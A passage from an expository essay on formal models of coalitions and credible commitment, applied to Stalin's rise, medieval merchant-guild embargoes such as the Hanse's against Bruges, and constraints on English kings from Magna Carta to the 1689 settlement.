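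Nobody measured Beria's power independently of his fall. If the four successors had had powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, then under the same model Beria would have survived and the weakest of them would have died. The example shows that the model can produce an outcome like Beria's fall, not that it predicted it.

The struggle of the 1920s fits the model less well. In the model, agents who foresee everything need at most one purge to reach the final coalition, and nobody helps to eliminate a colleague only to be eliminated in a later round. Zinoviev and Kamenev did that, as did Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky after them, so at least one of the model's assumptions must have failed.

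The assumption most likely to have failed is that power was fixed and known. A coalition with powers of 3, 4 and 5 is safe only while its strongest member stays below 7, the combined power of the other two. A partner whose power is growing is therefore dangerous even if the coalition is balanced when it forms. Stalin's power grew during the alliance because he was filling the party with officials who owed him their posts. Zinoviev and Kamenev thought little of him as a theorist and seem to have worried more about Trotsky's fame than about Stalin's appointments.

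People may also fail to look ahead. Students at the University of Hawaii played a version of the model for money, with three players whose powers were 20, 35 and 45. Players who looked ahead would have kept all three together, since none was stronger than the other two combined. But all three stayed together in only about 30 percent of the early games and about 40 percent of the later ones. When a stronger player offered to join the weakest against the third, roughly half of the weakest players accepted. When the weakest player proposed such a pact to the player with 35 and it passed, that partner went on to take everything 79 percent of the time.

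In the model, agents lose almost nothing by eliminating another agent. A real purge can fail or set off a civil war, and large enough losses would protect a strong agent. In the first struggle, the agent with 3 raises its share of the prize from 14 to 25 percent by helping to eliminate the strongest. It would do better to stay out if it lost more than 11 percent of the prize by taking part and leaving the strongest in place did not endanger it. Elimination was also less final in the 1920s than in the model. Trotsky kept his Politburo seat for 21 months after losing the army, so Zinoviev and Kamenev could still turn to him as an ally.

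The model has no binding rules, but the party had one. In 1921, at Lenin's urging, it banned organized opposition to the policy of its Central Committee. Anyone who gathered allies against the majority therefore broke party rules, while the majority could organize freely. The ban let whoever held the majority punish the first people to resist, which is the opposite of what a coalition of weaker agents needs. Stalin later used the ban to expel his opponents.

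### Higher thresholds and promises that bind

Acemoglu and colleagues found that requiring a supermajority to expel someone can make a group less safe. Suppose agents with power of 3, 4 and 5 need more than 58 percent of the power present to expel anyone. The agents with 3 and 4 together hold 58.3 percent, so they can expel the agent with 5. The remaining pair would be stable, because the agent with 4 would hold only 57 percent of its power, too little to expel the one with 3. Raising the threshold further does not always make people safer. In the original group of four, a threshold of 75 percent would protect everyone, because any three agents strong enough to expel the fourth include a stable pair that could then expel one of them. At 80 percent, no pair could take over from the agents with 4, 5 and 10, so those three could safely expel the weakest. The model also assumes that everyone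 obeys the threshold, but a faction that controls the police may ignore it.

Lasting commitments change the result in another way. If some agents can merge permanently into a party before the struggle starts, the majority with the least total power rules, whether or not its members trust each other. In the second struggle, this majority is the weakest agent and the strongest, which together have 12 of the 23 units. The weakest agent survives because its partner can no longer turn on it. The strongest also gains, because it can now make believable promises. A court in which supporters can depose a ruler who cheats one of them could serve the same purpose.

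*Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on how much binding promises matter to a strong player. At Wuhan University, 240 participants played in groups of four, in which one player had 9 votes (or 7 in other sessions) and the other three had 4 each. Any coalition with a majority of the votes could win a prize. In some sessions, the players made one binding agreement on both the coalition and the division of the prize. In others, they formed a coalition first and divided the prize afterwards, and the division needed more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. Under this second rule, a player with 9 votes could dictate the division to a single weak partner, but a player with 7 could not.

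When the strong player had 9 votes and agreements were binding, 94.5 percent of the winning coalitions consisted of the strong player and one weak player. When the prize was divided later, only 37 percent did, and the three weak players united against the strong one in 50.7 percent of cases. The strong player's average share of the prize fell from 64 to 32 percent. With 7 votes, the strong player remained a popular partner under both rules. The three weak players had equal votes, so none had to fear being dominated by another.

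The strong players were less ruthless than the agents in the model. Those with 9 votes offered a lone partner nothing in only 43 percent of cases, and these partners received 26 percent of the prize on average. This was still less than the third that each weak player usually got by uniting with the other two. Letting the players exchange messages about how they would divide the prize did not help the strong ones. More than half of the offers that strong players made in these messages were more generous than what they proposed once the coalition had formed, and the weak players united even more often.

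## Medieval merchant guilds that boycotted rulers

Unlike Stalin's colleagues, who could not take their share of power elsewhere, medieval merchants could take their goods to another port, so a ruler who wanted their tolls had a reason to treat them well. But once the goods were inside the city, the ruler could seize them or let the townspeople do so. In about 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an English trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, beat them, put six in the stocks and carried off their money and silver cups. Greif (2006), in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, quotes King Edward I's complaint in 1283 that poor protection was keeping many foreign merchants away from England.

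Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argued that merchant guilds made rulers' promises of safety believable. A merchant guild was an association of traders, usually from one town, that could make rules for its members. If a ruler abused a member, the guild could declare an embargo, banning all members from trading in that ruler's city. On this account, rulers welcomed guilds of foreigners because merchants would believe a promise of safety only if breaking it was expensive.

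### Why staying away one by one fails

The model has one ruler and many similar merchants. Each year, the merchants decide whether to come. The ruler collects a toll from those who do, then either pays to protect them or cheats some of them by keeping the money.

Suppose that when *x* merchants come, their trade is worth *x*(200 − *x*)/100 units. Because the merchants compete with each other, each one adds less than the one before. Trade is worth most, 100 units, at the efficient volume of 100 merchants, where the hundredth adds only 0.01. At that volume, the ruler collects 10 in tolls and spends 5 on protection, keeping 5 a year.

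The ruler saves 0.05 by cheating one merchant. If only the victim then stays away, trade shrinks by 0.01 and the ruler loses 0.0005 a year. A ruler who values next year's income at 80 percent of this year's would count all these future losses as 0.002 today, one twenty-fifth of the gain. Greif and his coauthors proved that, at the efficient volume of trade, the threat of losing only the victim's business cannot deter the ruler from cheating, no matter how much the ruler cares about the future.

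Word of mouth gives merchants limited protection. In the example, the ruler gains from cheating unless at least five merchants leave for every one cheated. If the same trade were divided among 10,000 smaller merchants, 50 would have to leave. The model treats each merchant as infinitely small, so no fixed number of merchants leaving in sympathy is enough to deter the ruler.

### An embargo that members can break

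If every merchant stays away whenever the ruler cheats anyone, the ruler has to weigh the gain from cheating against all future income from the city's trade. The embargo then deters cheating as long as

*c* ≤ γ(τ − *c*), where γ = δ/(1 − δ).

Here *c* is the cost of protection and τ is the toll, both per unit of trade, and δ is the value the ruler places today on one unit of income next year. The left side is what the ruler saves by cheating, and the right side is today's value of all the later income an embargo would stop. In the example, *c* is 0.05, τ is 0.10 and δ is 0.8, so γ is 4 and the condition is 0.05 ≤ 0.20. A ruler who cheated everyone would gain 5 and lose 20.

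But merchants may not obey the embargo. A merchant who returned alone to the empty market would trade goods worth about 2 units, twice the usual amount. The ruler could save 0.1 by cheating this merchant but would lose future income worth 0.4, so the merchant can now believe a promise of safety without any guild. The same holds for each merchant who returns, until there are about 86 of them. After that, one more merchant's future tolls are again worth too little to restrain the ruler, but trade has already recovered to 98 units.

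A ruler who foresees this can cheat 14 merchants and make peace with the rest.

| After the ruler cheats 14 of the 100 merchants | Gain now | Value today of the income lost later |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 14 stay away | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| The guild declares an embargo, but the other 86 return | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| The guild keeps all 100 away | 0.70 | 20 |

The leaky embargo would still deter the ruler from cheating seven merchants or fewer. With other numbers, it might prevent cheating altogether. But a ruler who cares more about the future can break an embargo more easily, because individual merchants have more reason to trust such a ruler. If δ were 0.95, about 97 merchants would return.

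A guild that can punish its own members can stop them from trading during an embargo. The toll can then be lower than it would have to be if some merchants kept trading. In the example, it must still be at least 6.25, because below that even a perfect embargo would cause the ruler too small a loss to work.

### What a guild could take from its members

In the game of five against one, a coalition needed a penalty from outside the dispute to outweigh the dominant agent's bribes. Many guilds had such a penalty because they could expel members who broke their rules. A guild often held exclusive rights to trade in its home town, or exemption from the tolls there. Greif argues that these local privileges discouraged merchants from breaking an embargo abroad, because they would lose the privileges if they did.

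Under rules that Flemish merchants trading in England wrote in 1240, anyone from Ypres or Douai who defied the guild's decisions could no longer sell, lodge, eat or ship wool with the others. A member who ignored this ban paid a fine of five shillings. The fine matters because shunning a colleague is itself a collective action problem. In 1261, merchants from five towns also agreed to stop dealing with any English wool seller who cheated one of them and refused to make amends. Each town appointed one man to judge the complaints, so that members would not have to decide separately whether an embargo was justified.

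The Italian cities were large enough to enforce boycotts themselves. In 1340, the ruler of Tabriz, on the route from the Black Sea to Persia and China, confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Three years later, a Genoese merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill in the Pamir mountains on his way to China. He left his goods with his companions and took the shortest way home, through Tabriz. His father had to defend him before Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted him because his illness was an act of God and he had carried no merchandise.

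In 1344, the ruler of Tabriz promised compensation and better treatment. Genoa lifted the embargo and its merchants hurried back. They were robbed again, losing goods worth 200,000 lire, and many of them died. When a later ruler invited the Genoese and Venetians to return, they refused because he could not give them the guarantees they wanted. The Genoese had won a promise by holding to the embargo, but they could not make the ruler keep it. In the numerical example, any ruler who values next year's income at less than half of this year's will cheat despite a perfect embargo. A ruler who expects to lose power soon might value future income that little.

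### The Hanse learns to hold an embargo

The German Hanse was a league of merchant guilds from northern Germany, the Low Countries and the Baltic, with about 70 core towns by 1300. Its merchants in Bruges, the main market of Flanders, belonged to a Kontor, or trading office, open to any German merchant who came to the city. In 1280, after repeated abuses, the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their business to nearby Aardenburg. Bruges negotiated, and the Germans returned in 1282 with a new agreement.

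The city then respected the rights of other foreigners, including the well-organized Italians and Spaniards, but ignored its agreement with the Germans. Greif attributes the difference to the Germans' weaker discipline. The Kontor had authority only over Germans already in Bruges, so it could not stop others from coming during an embargo.

In 1284, after Norwegians plundered a German ship, the German towns banned exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. A chronicler reports a famine so severe that the Norwegians had to make amends. Bremen had refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor, or foreign trading post. Expelling a town was called *Verhansung*.

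From 1307 to 1309, the Germans boycotted Bruges again, this time without the other foreigners. The city gave way and kept its agreements for about fifty years. Then the war between England and France caused the Germans new losses, and Bruges refused to compensate them. In 1356, the towns took control of the Kontor through a common assembly, and in 1358 they declared another embargo. Any town or merchant that broke it would be excluded from the Hanse forever.

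Bruges tried to divide its opponents by offering trading privileges to individual towns. Kampen, which was not in the Hanse, accepted, but the Hanseatic city of Cologne refused. Meanwhile, the Kontor moved to Dordrecht in the neighboring county of Holland. Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders* describes how grain became scarce in Bruges, until the Flemings accepted almost all of the Hanse's demands in the summer of 1360. The new privileges were unusually detailed, which left Bruges less room to reinterpret them.

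These events fit the theory well, since the Germans did better against Bruges after they had learned to punish towns that broke an embargo. But there were only a few embargoes, and other things changed between them. Flanders relied on imported grain, much of it from the German Baltic coast, so the Hanse could do more damage than most merchants could.

### The limits of leaving

In May 1388, after losses from war, piracy and confiscation, the Hanse left Flanders again in an embargo. It forbade its members to trade with Flemings or handle goods that had passed through the county. Lambert and Sicking (2025), in *Counts, cities and commerce*, found that between August 1389 and September 1392, the body representing the main Flemish cities devoted at least 40 of its 141 meetings to getting the Hanse back. In 1392, the Flemings agreed to pay 11,000 pounds groats, an enormous sum, and to apologize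 formally.

They conceded little else, and the new charter added only modestly to the privileges of 1360. Holland had already offered the Hanse nearly all of those privileges and some further guarantees, but the Hanse still went back to Bruges. The Genoese also chose Bruges, although Holland had offered them low tolls, retail trade and their own courts, none of which the Flemish treaty of 1395 gave them. The Genoese even had to promise that for ten years they would offer their imports to northwestern Europe for sale in Flanders first.

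Merchants were drawn to Bruges partly because so many others were already there. Each was a possible customer, supplier or source of credit, so a group that moved to Dordrecht on its own gave up much of its business. This gave the rulers of Bruges an advantage that Holland could not match by offering a better charter. Greif and his coauthors leave competing markets out of their model and assume that merchants who stay away from the city lose only the profit they would have made there.

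The Hanse's discipline also had limits. In the 1450s, it moved the Kontor away from Bruges again, but many merchants ignored the embargo. The Kontor returned in 1457 having gained little, and the Hanse never imposed another embargo on Flanders.

### Did the guilds need to punish anyone?

von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that an embargo can hold even if the guild has no power over its members. They point out that merchants often ended an embargo once the ruler had paid for their losses, as Genoa did in 1344, and they build this into the model. A ruler facing an embargo can then recover the whole market by paying compensation. One merchant who sneaks back is worth very little by comparison, and the guild will not avenge an embargo-breaker. The ruler therefore has every reason to cheat that merchant and then settle with the guild.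 Each merchant who expects the others to stay away does better to stay away too.

Their second objection is about how much the ruler saves by cheating. In the original model, a ruler who cheats 1 percent of the merchants saves 1 percent of the cost of protection, although those merchants add almost nothing to the total value of trade. If the ruler saved only as much as the cost of protection would fall without those merchants, a boycott by the victims alone would deter cheating under the same condition as a full embargo. But this objection does not apply when the ruler takes the merchants' goods, as in Tabriz.

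The Hanse's history gives some support to the original view that embargoes required discipline. The towns probably wouldn't have needed to expel Bremen or threaten permanent exclusion if every merchant had preferred to obey, and the merchants of the 1450s did not obey. Compensation may have made embargoes easier to maintain while still leaving a need for discipline.

The new version also requires the guild to limit its membership and the ruler to deny protection to non-members. Von der Fehr and Harbord note that a guild with this power could hold trade below the efficient volume, or demand lower tolls in return for letting trade grow. The rule that sustains an embargo can therefore be used to run a cartel, a group of sellers that limits competition to raise its members' profits.

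### The guild as a cartel

In *The Economics of Guilds* (2014), the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argues that the guilds' main business was cooperating with rulers to take money from everyone else. A ruler gave guild members the exclusive right to a trade. The members then charged more than they could have under competition and passed some of the profit back to the ruler.

*The Political Economy of Merchant Guilds* (Dessí and Ogilvie, 2004) models why a ruler would want such a deal. Suppose a tax collector could raise 100 from a town's trade in a good year and 40 in a bad one, with both equally likely. The ruler cannot tell which kind of year it was, so a dishonest collector can always hand over 40. A guild with a monopoly can instead pay 30 in advance and 40 at the end of each year. The ruler then gets 70, the full average value, without having to know anything about local conditions.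 A collector would be too poor to pay in advance, but merchants can pool their money. Their customers lose because the guild charges the full monopoly price in good years, whereas a ruler who had to set one tax rate for all years would have set a low one.

Dessí and Ogilvie point out that most merchant guilds were local. Their members lived under the ruler who had granted their privileges, so they could not easily boycott him. Guilds that traded abroad were mostly branches of these local guilds and often relied on their home governments. For example, when the ruler of Ceuta in North Africa confiscated Genoese goods in 1231, Genoa sent its fleet. The theory of Greif and his coauthors therefore explains at most what some guilds did abroad, not why most guilds existed.

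Greif and Ogilvie both cite the Pisan attack on the Genoese quarter of Constantinople in 1162. Greif uses it to show how badly merchants abroad needed protection. Ogilvie notes that the attackers were themselves guild members. About 1,000 members of the Pisan merchant guild attacked some 300 members of the Genoese one and looted goods worth 30,000 bezants. She adds that merchants could be safe without guilds. The ruler of Champagne, in northeastern France, declared in 1148 that he would not tolerate attacks on merchants traveling to his fairs, because such attacks would ruin the fairs. He and his successors protected all visitors with highway police and sometimes with military force.

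Greif's main reply is that a cartel theory does not explain why powerful rulers helped foreign merchants organize, even when those merchants could not force them to. A cartel should also reduce trade, but trade often grew after a ruler recognized a guild. Catalan trade with Sicily, for example, expanded within months after Catalan merchants gained privileges there and the right to their own consul in 1286.

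Neither point is conclusive. Rulers could welcome foreign guilds for the money, and the Genoese received better privileges in Flanders in 1414 partly because they had lent the count a large sum. It is also hard to credit the guilds with the growth of trade. Genoese trade with North Africa more than doubled after a 1161 treaty that protected the merchants but barely reduced their customs duties, which is good evidence that safety mattered. But Greif explains that the treaty held because Genoa and the North African ruler were political allies, so we can learn little about embargoes from it.

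The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that some well-organized guilds punished foreign rulers for abuses. This claim is compatible with much of what Ogilvie says about how guilds treated everyone else, and Greif himself accepts that the Hanse later crushed its competitors to protect its position.

### Who paid for the protection

A guild that protects only its members prevents free riding, since nobody is protected without paying the fee and obeying the rules. But it also gives members a reason to keep others unsafe. If a ruler protects everyone, guild membership becomes less valuable, and the guild has less to take away from a member who breaks an embargo.

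How much this hurts outsiders depends partly on how easily they can join. The German offices abroad were open to any German merchant, and some English towns let people from elsewhere join their guilds for a fee. Other guilds shut out women, Jews, migrants and anyone who could not afford to join. Customers had no vote in any guild. Embargoes also hurt people who had not robbed anyone, such as the Norwegians who went hungry after 1284.

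A bargain between a ruler and a guild can be stable and satisfy both sides while harming people outside it. Ten years after its victory over Bruges, the Hanse gained exclusive rights over the fairs of Skåne, in what is now southern Sweden. English and Dutch merchants came less often, the fairs shrank and the range of goods narrowed. In Bergen, the Norwegian crown began to cut back the Hanse's privileges after 1440. Merchants from Holland arrived in large numbers, and Norway's trade grew.

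## The limits placed on English kings, 1215 to 1689

A merchant robbed by a ruler could trade elsewhere, but an English landowner could not move his land, so he had to resist the king or put up with him. Twice, landowners resisted together and made a king accept written limits. Magna Carta, which King John granted in June 1215, failed within months, but the settlement of 1689 lasted, and no monarch since has taxed England without Parliament's consent.

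### Twenty-five barons

King John lost Normandy to the king of France and pressed his barons hard for money to win it back. The barons were great landowners who owed him military service. John took hostages, imposed debts that some families could hardly repay, and exploited his right to control the lands of underage heirs. After his expensive alliance against France lost the Battle of Bouvines in 1214, a coalition of barons rebelled.

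Koyama (2026) explains in *Political and Institutional Development in England* why the barons could risk rebellion. They had their own castles and soldiers, and feudal custom let a lord renounce his loyalty to a king who had wronged him without becoming a traitor. The Crown executed no English earl for open rebellion between 1076 and 1306. Koyama and two colleagues also found that a baron was more likely to join the revolt if the rebels in his family network held more castles. This may be because relatives shared a grievance, but it also fits the idea that a coalition becomes safer to join as it gets stronger.

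The charter bears many traces of haste, according to the introduction to the Internet History Sourcebooks Project's *The Text of Magna Carta*. Its clause 61 nevertheless sets out a detailed procedure for enforcing the rest:

1. The barons choose twenty-five of their number.
2. If the king or one of his officials breaks the charter, any four of the twenty-five can ask the king to put it right.
3. If he has not done so within forty days, the four take the matter to the others. When they disagree, the majority of those present decides.
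4. The twenty-five, with the help of the whole country, seize the king's castles, lands and possessions. They may not harm him, the queen or their children.
5. Once they judge that he has made amends, everyone obeys him as before.

Anyone could swear to help the twenty-five barons, and John had to order the unwilling to swear too. He also promised not to ask anyone to cancel the charter.

On paper, this procedure solved three of a coalition's problems. It gave victims somewhere to complain, settled who would decide whether the king had broken the rules, and set out when people should act together. But seizing a king's castles means war, and the barons had no milder way to punish a small breach. The twenty-five also came from one side of the quarrel, so John's supporters had little reason to trust their judgment. John gained only peace from keeping the charter, and he expected to win a war.

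Neither side trusted the other enough to disarm. The rebels held on to London, and John asked Pope Innocent III, his feudal overlord, to annul the charter. The pope did so in August. By October, John was besieging Rochester Castle, and the rebels soon offered the crown to the French king's son. After John died in 1216, the regents for his young son reissued the charter without clause 61.

The charter survived partly because later kings needed money. In 1225, Henry III confirmed a new version in return for a tax. Koyama cites a historian who regards that year's assembly as in some sense the first parliament. Parliament could grant taxes in return for the redress of grievances, but only when the king chose to call it. If he managed without one, his subjects could still do little except rebel. Edward II, Richard II, Henry VI, Edward IV and Richard III all lost their thrones by force.

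### Why sparing one group works

The barons of 1215 could restrain John only while enough of them acted together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modeled this problem as a game between a ruler and two groups of subjects, A and B. The ruler can exploit one group or both, and loses power only if both resist. The groups choose at the same time, and a group that resists loses 1 unit. Cason and Mui based their laboratory game on this model.

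The table uses the payoffs from the laboratory version. Each cell gives the results for the ruler, A and B, in that order.

| The ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects both | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Exploits A and favors B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Exploits both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

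If the ruler exploits both groups, each would gain by resisting together with the other. They may fail to coordinate, but the ruler risks joint resistance. The probability of that resistance must be below one third for the ruler to expect a larger gain from exploiting both groups than from exploiting one.

Exploiting A alone is safer for the ruler. A loses 6 units, of which the ruler keeps 2, gives 1 to B and wastes 3. B gets 9 by staying out, 8 by resisting alone and 7 by resisting with A. Since B is better off staying out whatever A does, A knows that resistance would fail, and submits. A would submit even without the gift to B, because B would still have 8 by staying out and only 7 after a successful revolt.

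If the game goes on indefinitely, B also has to consider what the ruler will do next. Suppose B values each round's payoff at 80 percent of the previous round's, which makes a constant payoff in all later rounds worth four times that payoff now. If B helps A, B gets 7 this round instead of 9, but the ruler then respects both groups and B gets 8 in every later round, worth 7 + 4 × 8 = 39 in all. If B stays out and the ruler goes on exploiting only A, B gets 9 every round, worth 45, and has no reason to help. But if staying out destroys the trust between the groups, so that the ruler can exploit both from then on, B gets only 2 in every later round, and staying out is worth 9 + 4 × 2 = 17.

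Weingast showed that both groups can be safe if each resists any abuse of either group as long as the other has always done the same. Once one fails to resist, neither ever resists again. With these payoffs, that threat is enough to make B help A whenever B values the next round at more than a quarter of the present one. However, endless exploitation of A is also an equilibrium, no matter how much the groups care about the future.

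A written rule can help the groups reach the better equilibrium, in which they defend each other. Suppose the king collects a new customs duty. Merchants may call it robbery while landowners regard it as his ancient right, so neither group can count on the other. If both have accepted a rule against taxes without Parliament's consent, they only need to ask whether Parliament consented, and each knows the other is applying the same test. For one group to help the other, the rule has to cover abuses of either, and the group giving help has to believe that ignoring the abuse would put its own protection at risk.

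### Testing the game on students

Cason and Mui's experiments, with 522 students in Australia and the United States, show how hard it is to reach the better equilibrium. In one version, the same leader and two responders stayed together for a random number of rounds, with a 7 in 8 chance of continuing after each. Mutual protection becomes possible when that chance is only 1 in 4, yet in the later rounds leaders still exploited at least one responder 87.9 percent of the time. The rate was above 93 percent in five of the six sessions and 40.4 percent in the sixth.

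When the responders could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist, the average fell to 53.2 percent, but the sessions still ranged from 15.1 to 81.4 percent. In games with a fixed length of eight rounds, messages reduced exploitation from 79.8 to 60.1 percent. Messages also prevented some of the wasted effort that occurred when only one of the two responders resisted. This happened in 28 to 42 percent of divide-and-conquer attempts without messages, depending on the version, and in 22 to 29 percent with them.

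Thirty of the eight-round games began with at least one attempt to divide the responders but ended in lasting peace. In 26 of these, the favored responder resisted at some point. Messages about the current round predicted resistance better than past behavior did.

Each message in these experiments stated only one of two choices. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), joint resistance succeeded 58 percent of the time when responders could write freely and 15 percent when their communication was more restricted. Privacy also matters, because in another experiment leaders who could read the responders' messages used them to choose whom to exploit.

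These results support Weingast's view that a ruler's subjects need help to coordinate. They do not show whether a written rule provides that help, because the students could see exactly what the leader had done and never had to agree on whether it was an abuse.

### Why a ruler might want to be removable

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) argues that someone who wants to become a ruler can gain from facing subjects who could depose him. He has to promise rewards to the people who fight for him, and after the victory he will be tempted to keep the rewards for himself. If nothing can stop him from doing so, nobody has a reason to fight for him.

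In Myerson's numerical example, a country yields its ruler 90 units a year, and a challenger appears every five years on average. Each contender has 30 captains, and each captain loses 5 units every time he fights. A captain with an even chance of winning needs a promise of 2.5 units a year to make fighting worthwhile. Paying all 30 captains costs the ruler 75 units a year and leaves him 15.

The ruler's choice after the victory depends on what the captains can do if he cheats one of them.

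| The ruler's choice after winning | Value to the ruler of all his future income |
|---|---|
| He pays the captains | 100 |
| He cheats, and they abandon him when the next challenger appears | 360 |
| He cheats, and they depose him at once | 0 |

The captains' threat to abandon the ruler later is too weak to make him keep his promise, because he can keep the full 90 a year until a challenger arrives. They foresee this and refuse to fight for him. A leader can make a promise they believe if he gathers them in a court that can depose him immediately. Before the battle, he has an even chance of a reign worth 100, so his expected payoff is 50. A leader without such a court gets no support and has no chance of winning.

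The court also lets captains learn how the leader treats other captains. If each captain knows only about his own dealings with the leader, the leader cannot recruit anyone when his rivals have more than about 12 captains. A court that can only withhold support from the leader in the next battle raises this limit to about 16. A court that can depose him at once raises it to about 38.

Such a court protects its own members, but the ruler can still cheat everyone else unless the courtiers would take that as a sign that they are next. Myerson suggests that a formal constitution restrains a ruler in the same way if his supporters would see a breach of it as a betrayal of themselves. Supporters who share all the income equally, instead of leaving the surplus to a leader, have a reason to keep their group small, because each new member reduces their shares. In the example, rival groups of equals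 settle at 18 members each instead of 30.

Myerson assumes in his model that supporters can act together to remove a ruler who cheats one of them. In Weingast's game, this can fail because the ruler may be able to keep the others content. Myerson treats Stalin's tyranny over his own party as an exception that was possible only because his early supporters misjudged him.

### A king turns on his own supporters

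The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, had trouble making believable promises. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how James I offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1617, the Crown made Londoners lend it almost £100,000 for one year at 10 percent interest. It paid the first year's interest, then nothing for years, and repaid the loan in 1628.

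Parliament offered the Stuart kings taxes in return for limits on their power, and the kings usually refused. They could look for money elsewhere, such as by selling monopolies, and they could dismiss judges who ruled against them. The conflict led to a civil war, and in 1649 Parliament's side executed Charles I. The monarchy returned in 1660 after several attempts to govern without a king had failed.

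The events that followed resemble Weingast's game. Around 1680, the Whig party tried to exclude the future James II from the succession because he was a Catholic, while the Tory party defended him. The Crown then rewrote the charters of many towns to keep Whigs out of Parliament. Only one of the 104 members these towns elected in the mid-1680s was a Whig. Most Tories, whom the Crown had spared, did not object.

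James became king in 1685 and soon turned on the Tories too. He gave Catholics posts in the army, threatened the position of the Church of England and tried to fill Parliament with people personally loyal to him. The birth of his son in 1688 also raised the prospect of a Catholic dynasty. The University of Wisconsin's *The Glorious Revolution and the English Bill of Rights, 1688-89* recounts how Whigs and Tories then united and invited William of Orange to take the crown. William was the Dutch leader and had married James's Protestant daughter Mary. He landed with an experienced army in November, and James fled.

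Koyama, who studied the allegiances of 750 members of Parliament, regards the Tories' defection as decisive. James had favored the Tories but then gave them good reason to expect that they would be his next target, so staying out of the opposition was no longer the safe choice. The two parties also relied on William's army, without which they might have failed or never dared to try.

### What changed in 1689

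Parliament gave William and Mary the crown together with a declaration of their subjects' rights. The king could no longer suspend laws, raise taxes or keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament also gained the right to audit government spending. Judges came to hold their posts for as long as they behaved well, whereas earlier kings could dismiss them at will.

| | Magna Carta, 1215 | The settlement of 1689 |
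|---|---|---|
| Who could judge a breach | Twenty-five barons from one side | Parliament and the courts |
| Pressure short of war | A request and a forty-day wait | Refusing taxes |
| Last resort | Seizing the king's property | Replacing the king |
| What the king gained by complying | Peace | Regular tax revenue |

North and Weingast give two reasons why the new arrangement was self-enforcing. Two kings had lost their thrones within forty years, so William and his successors had to take the threat of removal seriously. Parliament had also agreed to provide enough tax revenue, which let William fight a major war against France. He therefore had less reason to break the rules and more to lose if he did. The barons in 1215 had offered John no comparable reward.

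Parliament could have become the next dominant agent. North and Weingast argue that the division of powers made this harder. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could approve it, and neither controlled the courts. The royal institutions for interfering with property had also disappeared in 1641, and many people would have opposed rebuilding them. These limits on Parliament weakened later in the eighteenth century as the Crown lost power.

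Other accounts put less weight on the design of the rules. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) argues that the settlement resulted from the growth of commercial farming and was neither innovative nor a compromise. Landowners who earned their income in the market depended less on royal favors and wanted equal treatment under the law. In Weingast's game, such people are harder to buy off. This could explain why a coalition could form in 1688, but it still needed rules to restrain the next king.

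### Did lenders trust the new government?

Lenders care whether a government keeps its promises, so North and Weingast used public borrowing to test their argument. Before 1688, the Crown could borrow only small amounts for short periods, at interest rates of 6 to 30 percent. Afterwards it borrowed far more, and the interest rate on long-term loans eventually fell.

| Years | Government debt | Interest on selected new long-term loans |
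|---|---|---|
| 1694–1695 | £8.4 million | 8 to 14% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1707–1710 | £21.4 million | 6.25% |
| 1720–1721 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730–1731 | £51.4 million | 3% |

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688, or 2 to 3 percent of national income, to about 40 percent of national income by 1697. Prices in 1720 were close to their level in 1688, so inflation does not explain the increase.

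Parliament made the loans safer by setting aside particular taxes to pay the interest. In 1694, the government invited the subscribers to a new loan to form the Bank of England, and they filled the £1.2 million subscription within about two weeks. The Bank handled the government's loans and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's permission. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, cutting the government off from further credit. A king who cheated one lender in 1617 could look for another, but the Bank, like a merchant guild, made it harder to cheat lenders one at a time.

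Several economic historians have challenged this account. As Koyama summarizes the debate, Gregory Clark found in 1996 that returns on farmland and land prices had been stable through the seventeenth century, even during the Civil War. If property had been very insecure before 1688, investors should have demanded higher returns. Others, including David Stasavage, found that access to credit took decades to improve and that some improvements had begun before the revolution.

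Sussman and Yafeh (2002), in *Constitutions and commitment*, found that British interest rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century, rose and fell with political instability, and moved with Dutch rates. The link with Dutch rates suggests that part of the later decline came from cheaper credit across Europe. Sussman and Yafeh also found that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of British debt even increased in the decades after 1688. They describe the volume of debt as low for nearly a century. North and Weingast's figures show the debt growing, so it can have been low only compared with something other than its earlier level, such as its later size.

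The evidence on interest rates is weaker than North and Weingast's table suggests, because their series begins with expensive wartime loans and ends with cheap peacetime ones. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. The growth in borrowing is harder to dismiss, since lenders provided many times more money while the government was fighting a costly war. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the revolution's importance by pointing to different constitutional reforms, and argues that earlier precedents did not make them less revolutionary.

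Lenders could have trusted Parliament's promises and still charged high interest rates after 1688, because James II and later his son tried to regain the throne with French help. A restored Stuart king would have had little reason to repay money that his enemies had borrowed to keep him out.

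## Alliances of states against a would-be hegemon

Soon after William III took the English crown, he brought England into a coalition with the Dutch, the Austrians, the Spanish and several smaller states against Louis XIV of France, the strongest ruler in Europe. When states ally against the strongest or most threatening state, political scientists call it balancing. A hegemon is a state that controls the foreign policy of most others in its region. Balance-of-power theory predicts that would-be hegemons will fail because weaker states will unite to stop them.

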